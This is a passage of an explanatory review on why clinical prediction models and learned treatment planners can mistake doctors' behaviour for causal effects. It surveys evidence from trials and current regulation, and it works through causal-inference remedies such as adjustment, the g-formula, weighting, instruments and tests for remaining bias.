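Models that could lead to such errors are common. Van Geloven's group cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Doctors had chosen those patients because they seemed suitable, so the predictions may not hold for patients doctors are unsure about. The purpose of some scores also makes a self-fulfilling prophecy possible.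 The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

The best-known failure of a deployed model was of a different kind, a failure of accuracy that an ordinary accuracy test exposed. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, but when researchers tested it at a large academic hospital, they found an AUC of 0.63. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

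None of these cases shows a learned planner harming a patient because it mistook behaviour for cause. That is only weak evidence of safety, since such harm would be very hard to trace. The affected patients would mostly have been expected to do badly already, and no record shows how they would have fared under different treatment. An investigator looking at a single death would find that the doctor had followed a plausible recommendation from a model with good test results.

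Controlled trials could detect the harm without tracing individual cases. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* recommends cluster randomised trials, which give the model to randomly chosen caregivers but not to others, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Comparing a hospital's outcomes before and after it introduces a model is less reliable, because staffing, other policies and the mix of patients may also change.

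*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a narrative review, counts only a handful of cluster randomised or similar trials of deployed models. One of these, a trial of the early-warning system CONCERN, found better outcomes, but the review cautions that other improvements in care may have contributed to them. It also reports that many AI early-warning systems have had no effect on mortality and that some may lengthen stays in intensive care. In emergency medicine, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only 2 of 20 studies evaluated a tool after deployment, and one of those consisted of interviews with 16 clinicians.

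There is even less evidence on models that choose treatments. Zhao describes reinforcement learning in healthcare as having produced many policies but little evidence from actual interventions. Randomised studies are more common for phone apps that prompt people to exercise or take their medicine, where a bad suggestion does little harm. These studies often measure whether people responded to the prompt rather than whether their health improved in the long run.

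### What the rules ask for

Regulators could require evidence that acting on a model helps patients, but most AI-specific rules focus on how well the model predicts.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, but it need not show that following them improves outcomes. Such a review might expose a rule as odd as "asthma lowers the risk of death", but a doctor who reviewed the radiotherapy model would find a sound reason for its forecast, because fast-growing tumours do kill sooner.

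For software that the FDA does regulate, its guiding principles call for monitoring after deployment and let developers plan some updates in advance, so that each one doesn't need a new approval. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concluded that this monitoring focuses mostly on predictive performance, and found the same emphasis in a European Medicines Agency paper on AI in the development and use of medicines. If such monitoring relied on the AUC, it would pass the model in the table that led to 22 more deaths and might flag the one that halved heart attacks.

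The EU's AI Act treats many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Their providers will have to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible, including by helping users stay aware of automation bias. For systems that keep learning after they go on the market, the Act also requires measures against feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement comes closer to addressing the retraining problem than the American principles do, but it may not cover a model that a developer retrains and releases as a new version. These high-risk duties, which the EU has postponed, do not require a comparison of patients treated with and without the model. The EU's separate rules for medical devices do require a clinical evaluation that considers benefit to patients, but this need not be a randomised trial.

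Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, a research tool with no legal force, to judge the quality of studies that develop or test prediction models, their risk of bias and whether they apply to a given group of patients. It assesses predictions, so a careful study of outcomes under current care could do well on it even if doctors would be wrong to base treatment decisions on the results. Van Geloven's group propose extending PROBAST+AI and the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI to cover the treatment each prediction assumes. The developers of QRISK3, for instance, would have to state whether a 10% risk applies to people who don't take statins or to people who may start taking them next year.

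## How can a model be made to predict the effect of an action?

Records of actions and outcomes alone are not enough to determine what an action does, so every remedy must add information or an assumption. Hospitals can collect some of the missing information fairly cheaply. The assumptions are a bigger problem because hospitals usually cannot check them.

### Recording the reasons

The most direct remedy is to give the model the reasons behind each action and apply the backdoor adjustment formula. With z for the recorded reason, it reads

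p(outcome | do(action)) = Σ p(z) × p(outcome | z, action).

In the check-up example, averaging over whether people are health-conscious gave the correct risk of 10%, with or without the check-up.

Rezende and colleagues explain that the variable can be anything that blocks the confounder's influence on the action, not just the confounder itself. Suppose health-conscious people attend more often only because 87.5% of them open the invitation letter, compared with 12.5% of everyone else. Anyone who opens it attends with probability 0.9, and anyone who doesn't with probability 0.1. The heart attack rate is then 6.25% among people who open the letter and 13.75% among those who don't, whether or not they attend. Half the population opens the letter, so the health service could average the two rates and again get the right answer, 10%, without knowing anything about people's habits.

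If hospital staff use a written risk score to decide whom to admit, a record of the score may be enough for a model to predict the effect of admission, provided staff sometimes depart from the score for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

A hospital could also spend a limited time recording a reason missing from its data. Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023) test this idea in *CAR-DESPOT* on a simulated robot that crosses a grid where an electromagnet sometimes interferes with its sensors. The robot cannot detect the interference, which affects both what it does and where it ends up. They assume that a survey team with better instruments measures the interference before the robot starts work. Their planner uses those measurements to average over the interference, and it performed better overall than the standard planner it extends.

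In the earlier vasopressor example, suppose doctors recorded for a few months which patients were already recovering. The model could learn the drug's effect in each group. As long as the mix of patients stayed the same, it would then correctly predict a normal blood pressure in 65% of patients with the drug and 50% without it, even for patients whose recovery status doctors hadn't recorded.

This is practical in a hospital, but someone has to know which information to record. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, point out that stored data cannot verify the absence of unmeasured confounders.

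### Reading an agent's intentions

An artificial agent can supply its reasons automatically. The corrected model of Rezende and colleagues uses the action that the agent intended before any random exploration:

1. The agent works out an intended action from everything it can see.
2. Occasionally it takes a random action instead. In the tree-search experiments, the probability of exploring was 1%.
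3. The records keep both the intended action and the action taken.
4. The model learns how often each intention occurs, and what follows each combination of intention and action.
5. The planner simulates an intention and then chooses the best action given that intention.

Suppose the agent in FuzzyBear always intends to hug the teddy and run from the grizzly. Half the time it intends to hug, and hugging earns 1. The other half it intends to run, and hugging would earn −0.5, so the planner runs and earns 0. The expected reward for entering the forest is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Staying at home earns 0.6, so the planner correctly stays there.

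This is more than the 0.25 that an agent earns by hugging every bear, because the planner can choose differently for each intention.

The value of 0.5 depends on the agent's intentions revealing which bear it has met. If the agent intends to hug 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, the model's estimate of the forest's value is 0.425. If its intentions are random, the estimate falls to 0.25. An agent that always intends the wrong action is as useful as one that is always right, because the planner can do the opposite of what the agent intends.

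The correction works because the bear can influence the action only through the intention. Whatever else determines the action is random, and the designers know the probabilities. They could record the agent's whole internal state instead of the intention, but the model would then have to predict many irrelevant details. The corrected model can evaluate only policies that use the information it simulates. To evaluate any other policy, the designers have to collect new data and retrain the model.

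A clinician's record contains no equivalent information about intention. Using the prescription as the intention would not help, because nearly every patient's treatment would match it and the model could not learn what happens when the two differ.

A hospital could create such data on purpose. Doctors would record which of two treatments they preferred for each patient, and a computer would then assign one at random. The model could learn how each treatment affects both the patients whose doctors preferred it and those whose doctors preferred the other. This is feasible only where doctors consider both treatments reasonable.

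### Treatments that change over time

Adjustment is harder when doctors make several decisions, because an early treatment can change the condition that prompts a later one.

Suppose doctors can give a drug on each of two days. On day 1 they choose at random who gets it, and the drug lowers the share of patients who have a fever on day 2 from 60% to 40%. On day 2 they give it to 75% of patients with a fever and 25% of the rest. The day 2 dose raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 50% in patients with a fever, and from 80% to 90% in the others.

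Among patients who had the first dose, the recovery rate was 63% for those who also had the second dose and 73% for those who did not. The second dose looks harmful because it went mostly to patients with a fever. Comparing patients with the same temperature corrects this. But the same comparison would hide the benefit of the first dose, which works entirely by preventing fever.

The g-formula simulates the fever instead of holding it fixed:

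1. Start from the patient's history.
2. Set the treatment according to the plan, whatever doctors usually do.
3. Predict the patient's next condition from the history and that treatment.
4. Add both to the history, and repeat until the plan ends.
5. Average the outcomes over many simulated patients.

If everyone gets both doses, 40% have a fever and 60% do not, so 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74% recover. If no one gets either dose, 60% have a fever and 40% do not, so 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56% recover.

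Inverse-probability weighting, the method used in the placebo reanalysis, gets the same answer from real patients whose treatment matched the plan. Each treatment decision has a probability that a patient with that history would receive that treatment. The patient's weight is 1 divided by the product of these probabilities.

Of 1,000 patients who had the first dose, 300 with a fever and 150 without had the second. Their weights are 1/0.75 and 1/0.25, so they represent 400 and 600 patients, and again 74% recover. The probability of treatment on day 1 is the same for everyone, so it cancels out.

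Like backdoor adjustment, the g-formula and weighting both need a record of the reasons for treatment and some variation in treatment, but they need these at every decision. The g-formula also needs a good model of how patients develop, while weighting needs a good model of how doctors decide. Doubly robust methods use both models and, with enough data, give the right answer if either is correct. They cannot correct for a reason that is missing from both models.

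A simulator can also go wrong if it generates several time steps at once from a list of all the treatments in them, as *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (Han, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) discusses. Doctors often give a drug in the third hour because the patient got worse in the second. The simulator can therefore use the later drug as evidence of the earlier decline, so its prediction again depends on the behaviour policy. To avoid this, it has to generate one condition, then one treatment, then the next condition. Any summary of the patient's history also has to keep every confounder, even one that adds little to forecasts.

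Hospitals can apply both methods to their existing records, and the methods should work best where doctors decide mostly from recorded measurements. *CaMeWM* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a simulator of liver tumours. The training data covered 79 patients, of whom 50 had conventional chemoembolisation, which delivers chemotherapy and blocks the tumour's blood supply, and 29 had a version with drug-loaded beads. The simulator generates a follow-up scan for each treatment, estimates survival and recommends one of the two. A rule excludes any treatment that the patient had an estimated probability below 5% of receiving.

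A separate doubly robust estimate, which does not use the generated scans, suggests that following the recommendations would add 9.6 weeks of survival over three years (95% interval 0.6 to 18.1). The effective sample size for this estimate, after weighting, is about 37 patients. The 5% rule never left a patient without a recommendation, so the study hardly tests it as a safeguard. One comparison method also used inverse-probability weights, and its reported scores imply that it recommended the beads for every patient. We cannot tell from the records which advice is better. Gao and colleagues state that the method fails if the patient's recorded history omits a confounder, however accurate the scans are.

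### Varying the action on purpose

In a randomised trial, researchers do not need to list the reasons why patients received each treatment, because they assigned the treatments at random. Hospitals already run such trials, and they remain the best source of evidence on a single important choice.

But a planner compares far more choices than trials can test. A trial would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in heart attacks from 10% to 9%. A sepsis planner that chooses among 25 treatments every four hours has 625 possible sequences after two steps.

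A micro-randomised trial collects more data from each participant by randomising repeatedly. A phone app might decide by chance, five times a day, whether to suggest a walk. Over 30 days, 100 participants would provide 15,000 random decisions. Researchers would learn less from these than from 15,000 separate people, because one person's responses are related. The design suits low-risk actions with quick effects, so a hospital could use it for reminders to staff or the timing of routine checks, but not to decide whether a patient in shock gets a vasopressor.

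An artificial agent can explore far more freely than a hospital, which can vary treatment only within the range that doctors consider acceptable. But occasional random actions seldom take even an artificial agent far from its usual behaviour. If it acts at random 1% of the time, it will take three random actions in a row about once in a million attempts.

### Learning from the results of its own actions

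Fixing self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world, requires changing how the model learns from actions. One way is to have the model try the actions itself and retrain it on the results. In the example with the prize and the frog, the model learned from experts that whoever opens a box finds a prize. Suppose it now opens 1,000 boxes without knowing where the prizes are, and finds about 500 prizes. After retraining on these results, it will predict a prize with probability ½. Because its choices didn't depend on where the prizes were, the observational and interventional predictions agree in the new data.

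Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five change from game to game. Experts in the training data know the whole code and open the padlock in at most 15 moves. A model trained on their games learns that the padlock opens once someone has set the five changing switches, so it guesses their settings and predicts that the padlock will open.

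The researchers then retrained the model on its own games, with its failures marked as failures. A measure of the gap between the model's predicted and actual success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected the false confidence, but the model still had no way of seeing the code. The expert games were still valuable, because a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

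Retraining also helps when a model avoids good moves because past players followed them with bad ones. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on every possible game of noughts and crosses and asked it to play as if it were going to win. When it moved first against an opponent that played at random, it averaged 0.71, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it averaged 0.83.

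The model has to be trained on the results of actions taken in the real world. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. The same would happen to a hospital simulator retrained on its own simulated patients.

Counterfactual teaching removes self-delusion with the help of an expert who knows the hidden facts:

1. The model predicts what the expert would do next.
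2. It picks its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation.
4. Training raises the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, and ignores whether the model's own action was good.
5. The world responds to the model's action, and the model learns to predict such responses in the ordinary way.

Suppose the model opens box 2 and finds a frog. When asked which box to open next, the expert says box 1. If the model had found the prize, the expert would have said box 2. The model learns to rely on the contents of the box because they help it predict the expert's answer, while its own choice of box does not.

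Stored records cannot replace the expert. If the model chooses a different treatment from the one on record, the rest of that record no longer applies. Switching to the record of another patient who received the chosen treatment doesn't help, because that patient's hidden condition may have been different. Ortega and colleagues call learning from demonstrations alone an open problem.

In a hospital, counterfactual teaching would mean giving patients the model's treatment while a doctor who knew better watched. The method is acceptable in a simulator, or for choices where either option is safe. Running the model silently alongside the doctors would be safer, but the outcomes would then result from the doctors' actions, not the model's.

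Retraining on the results of a model's own recommendations is more realistic. If a policy uses only recorded information, nothing outside the record confounds its decisions. This stops being true once doctors overrule it for reasons they don't write down. And if the policy always makes the same choice for the same kind of patient, there are no results from other choices to compare.

The hospital would need to mark which decisions came from the model. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an observed action and an imposed one as entirely different symbols. Three yes-or-no entries then have 64 possible histories instead of 8, so the model needs more data.

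### When a reason stays hidden

When statisticians can neither record the reason for a treatment nor randomise the treatment, they can still learn something about its effect if they find a variable with the right relation to the confounder.

An instrument is a variable that changes who gets a treatment, is unrelated to the confounders and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a health service randomly chooses whom to invite to a different, effective check-up. Of those invited, 60% attend and 9.2% have a heart attack. Of those not invited, 20% attend and 10% have a heart attack. The invitation raised attendance by 40 percentage points and cut heart attacks by 0.8 points, so attending lowered the risk by 0.8/0.4 = 2 points for people who attended because they were invited.

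This calculation assumes that the letter itself did not persuade anyone to eat better, and that it put nobody off attending. It also can't estimate the effect for people who would never come, whom a planner might most want to call in. Hospitals have possible instruments, such as which doctor happens to be on duty. But a doctor who prescribes a drug more often may also give better care in other ways, which would break the assumption that the instrument affects patients only through the drug.

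Another method uses proxies, which are measurements related to the hidden confounder. It needs one on the treatment side and one on the outcome side. In the vasopressor example, the outcome-side proxy could be a blood marker from a sample taken before treatment, if the result arrives too late to affect the decision. Suppose the marker is raised in 90% of patients who are getting worse and 10% of those who are recovering. The treatment-side proxy could be whether a nurse called a doctor an hour earlier.

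| Patients | Number | Marker raised | Normal pressure an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, earlier call | 80 | 86% | 42.5% |
| Treated, no call | 20 | 66% | 55% |
| Untreated, earlier call | 20 | 34% | 62% |
| Untreated, no call | 80 | 14% | 77% |

Among treated patients, a fall of 20 points in the share with a raised marker goes with a rise of 12.5 points in the share with normal pressure. The marker is raised in half of all 200 patients, so we extend this linear trend from 66% with a raised marker to 50%. This predicts that 65% would have normal pressure if everyone had the drug. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 50% if nobody had it. Both figures are correct, even though nobody recorded which patients were recovering.

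A straight line is enough here because the hidden condition has only two values. Li and colleagues extend the approach to long sequences of decisions and to treatments with a continuous dose. They use the previous observation and action as the treatment-side proxy. They estimate a bridge function instead of a line. This is a function of the observed variables whose average matches the expected outcome for each hidden condition.

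The method assumes that the proxies contain enough information about the hidden condition, and that the outcome-side proxy has no link with the treatment once the patient's full condition is taken into account. The paper suggests that the choice of hospital might serve as this proxy, which seems doubtful when hospitals differ in the treatments they prefer. It also suggests a result that arrives after the decision, which is more convincing. The paper's own application uses a survey of German families, so it doesn't show how well the method works on patients.

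A variable between the treatment and the outcome can occasionally help too. Rezende and colleagues give a frontdoor formula for cases where an action's whole effect passes through a variable that the confounder does not directly influence. Few drugs qualify, because most act in several ways and illness changes how the body responds to them.

Without any of these variables, researchers can calculate bounds on an action's effect. The 500 people who attend the original, useless check-up have 35 heart attacks. Suppose the other 500 would have between one and two times that risk if they attended. They would then have 35 to 70 heart attacks, bringing the total to between 70 and 105, compared with 100 now. A planner that expanded the programme only if the worst case meant fewer heart attacks than now would correctly not expand it.

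If we had assumed a limit of 1.5 times, below the true ratio of 1.86, the worst case would have been 87.5, and the planner would have paid for 500 useless appointments. As with the E-value, we can calculate how strong the hidden differences would have to be, but we cannot tell from the records how strong they are. A hospital can calculate bounds easily, and the choice of limit is a medical judgement that doctors can debate openly.

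### Why caution about rare treatments is not enough

Conservative algorithms like the one in the stroke study use a low estimate of each treatment's value, especially when the treatment has few records. This approach, called pessimism, protects patients from treatments that look effective only because a small group happened to do well.

Pessimism of this kind helps little when a treatment is common, because the margins of error are small. With 50,000 attenders and 50,000 non-attenders, the margins in the check-up example are about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. A pessimistic planner would put the risk at no more than 7.2% for people who attend and at least 12.7% for people who don't, so it would confidently recommend the useless check-up.

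Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, deal with confounding and limited data separately. They first use instruments, negative controls and proxies, sometimes from several datasets, to work out which causal effects the data can identify. They then apply pessimism to allow for thin coverage and sampling error. In the simplest version of their method, the statistical error halves when the amount of data quadruples. This guarantee holds only if the assumptions about the instruments and proxies are true.

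Liao and colleagues also mention that doctors withdraw treatment when patients move to comfort care, and that a policy learned from the records may copy this pattern for patients who could still recover. A planner that avoids only unusual decisions could still recommend withdrawal, because it is common near the end of life.

### Which tests can reveal a remaining shortcut?

A hospital that has applied one of these remedies will want to know whether it worked. The available tests detect different faults.

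| Test | What a failure reveals | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new patients | Poor forecasts | That forecasts hold when someone imposes the action |
| Changing the action in the model's input | A model that ignores the action | That its response is correct |
| Drugs with known effects, including inert and harmful ones | Wrong effects for those drugs | That effects of other drugs are right |
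| Negative controls | Bias that also affects the control | That no bias is specific to the main outcome |
| Real records with an invented treatment | A method that fails when the truth is known | That real records contain the confounders |
| Models trained under different treatment habits | Predictions that depend on those habits | That the hospitals share no bias |
| Agreement with past trials | Wrong average effects | That effects are right for other patients or treatments |
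| A randomised trial of the planner | Harm, or no useful benefit | That it will work elsewhere or after retraining |

A model's forecasts can become more accurate while its predictions of an action's effect get worse. Han and colleagues showed this with simulated tumours, where the dose did not depend on the tumour and there was no confounding. They gave their model an extra input that estimated how much drug remained in the body. In one version, the error in predicted tumour volume fell from 0.62 to 0.48, but the predicted benefit of a higher dose shrank from 96% of its true size to 80%. A hospital that chose a model by forecast accuracy would therefore pick the one that underestimates the benefit more.

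The same group also tested their model with an invented treatment. They added two simulated outcomes to 11,308 real intensive-care stays and made the treatment depend on the patient's condition. The model's error in predicting the effect of constant treatment was 0.488, compared with 0.804 for a prediction of no effect. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run, and the model had access to measurements taken after the forecast began. The researchers also chose what influenced the treatment, which they could not do with real doctors' decisions.

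Comparing models from different hospitals or periods takes little effort, and it would have exposed the check-up error, because the estimated benefit halved after the publicity campaign. Disagreement between models is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a shortcut, since a real effect can also differ between places. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models from different places can learn the same shortcut. For example, doctors everywhere discharge patients who have recovered, so models from every hospital could wrongly predict that discharging a patient aids recovery.

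A randomised trial of the planner tests whether patients do better when doctors use it. This is what matters most to patients, but the trial does not test whether the planner's predictions are right. Suppose a planner recommends the better of two drugs only because doctors have been giving that drug to healthier patients. The planner would pass the trial, but if doctors later gave the drug to sicker patients and the hospital retrained the model, the planner could switch to the worse drug.
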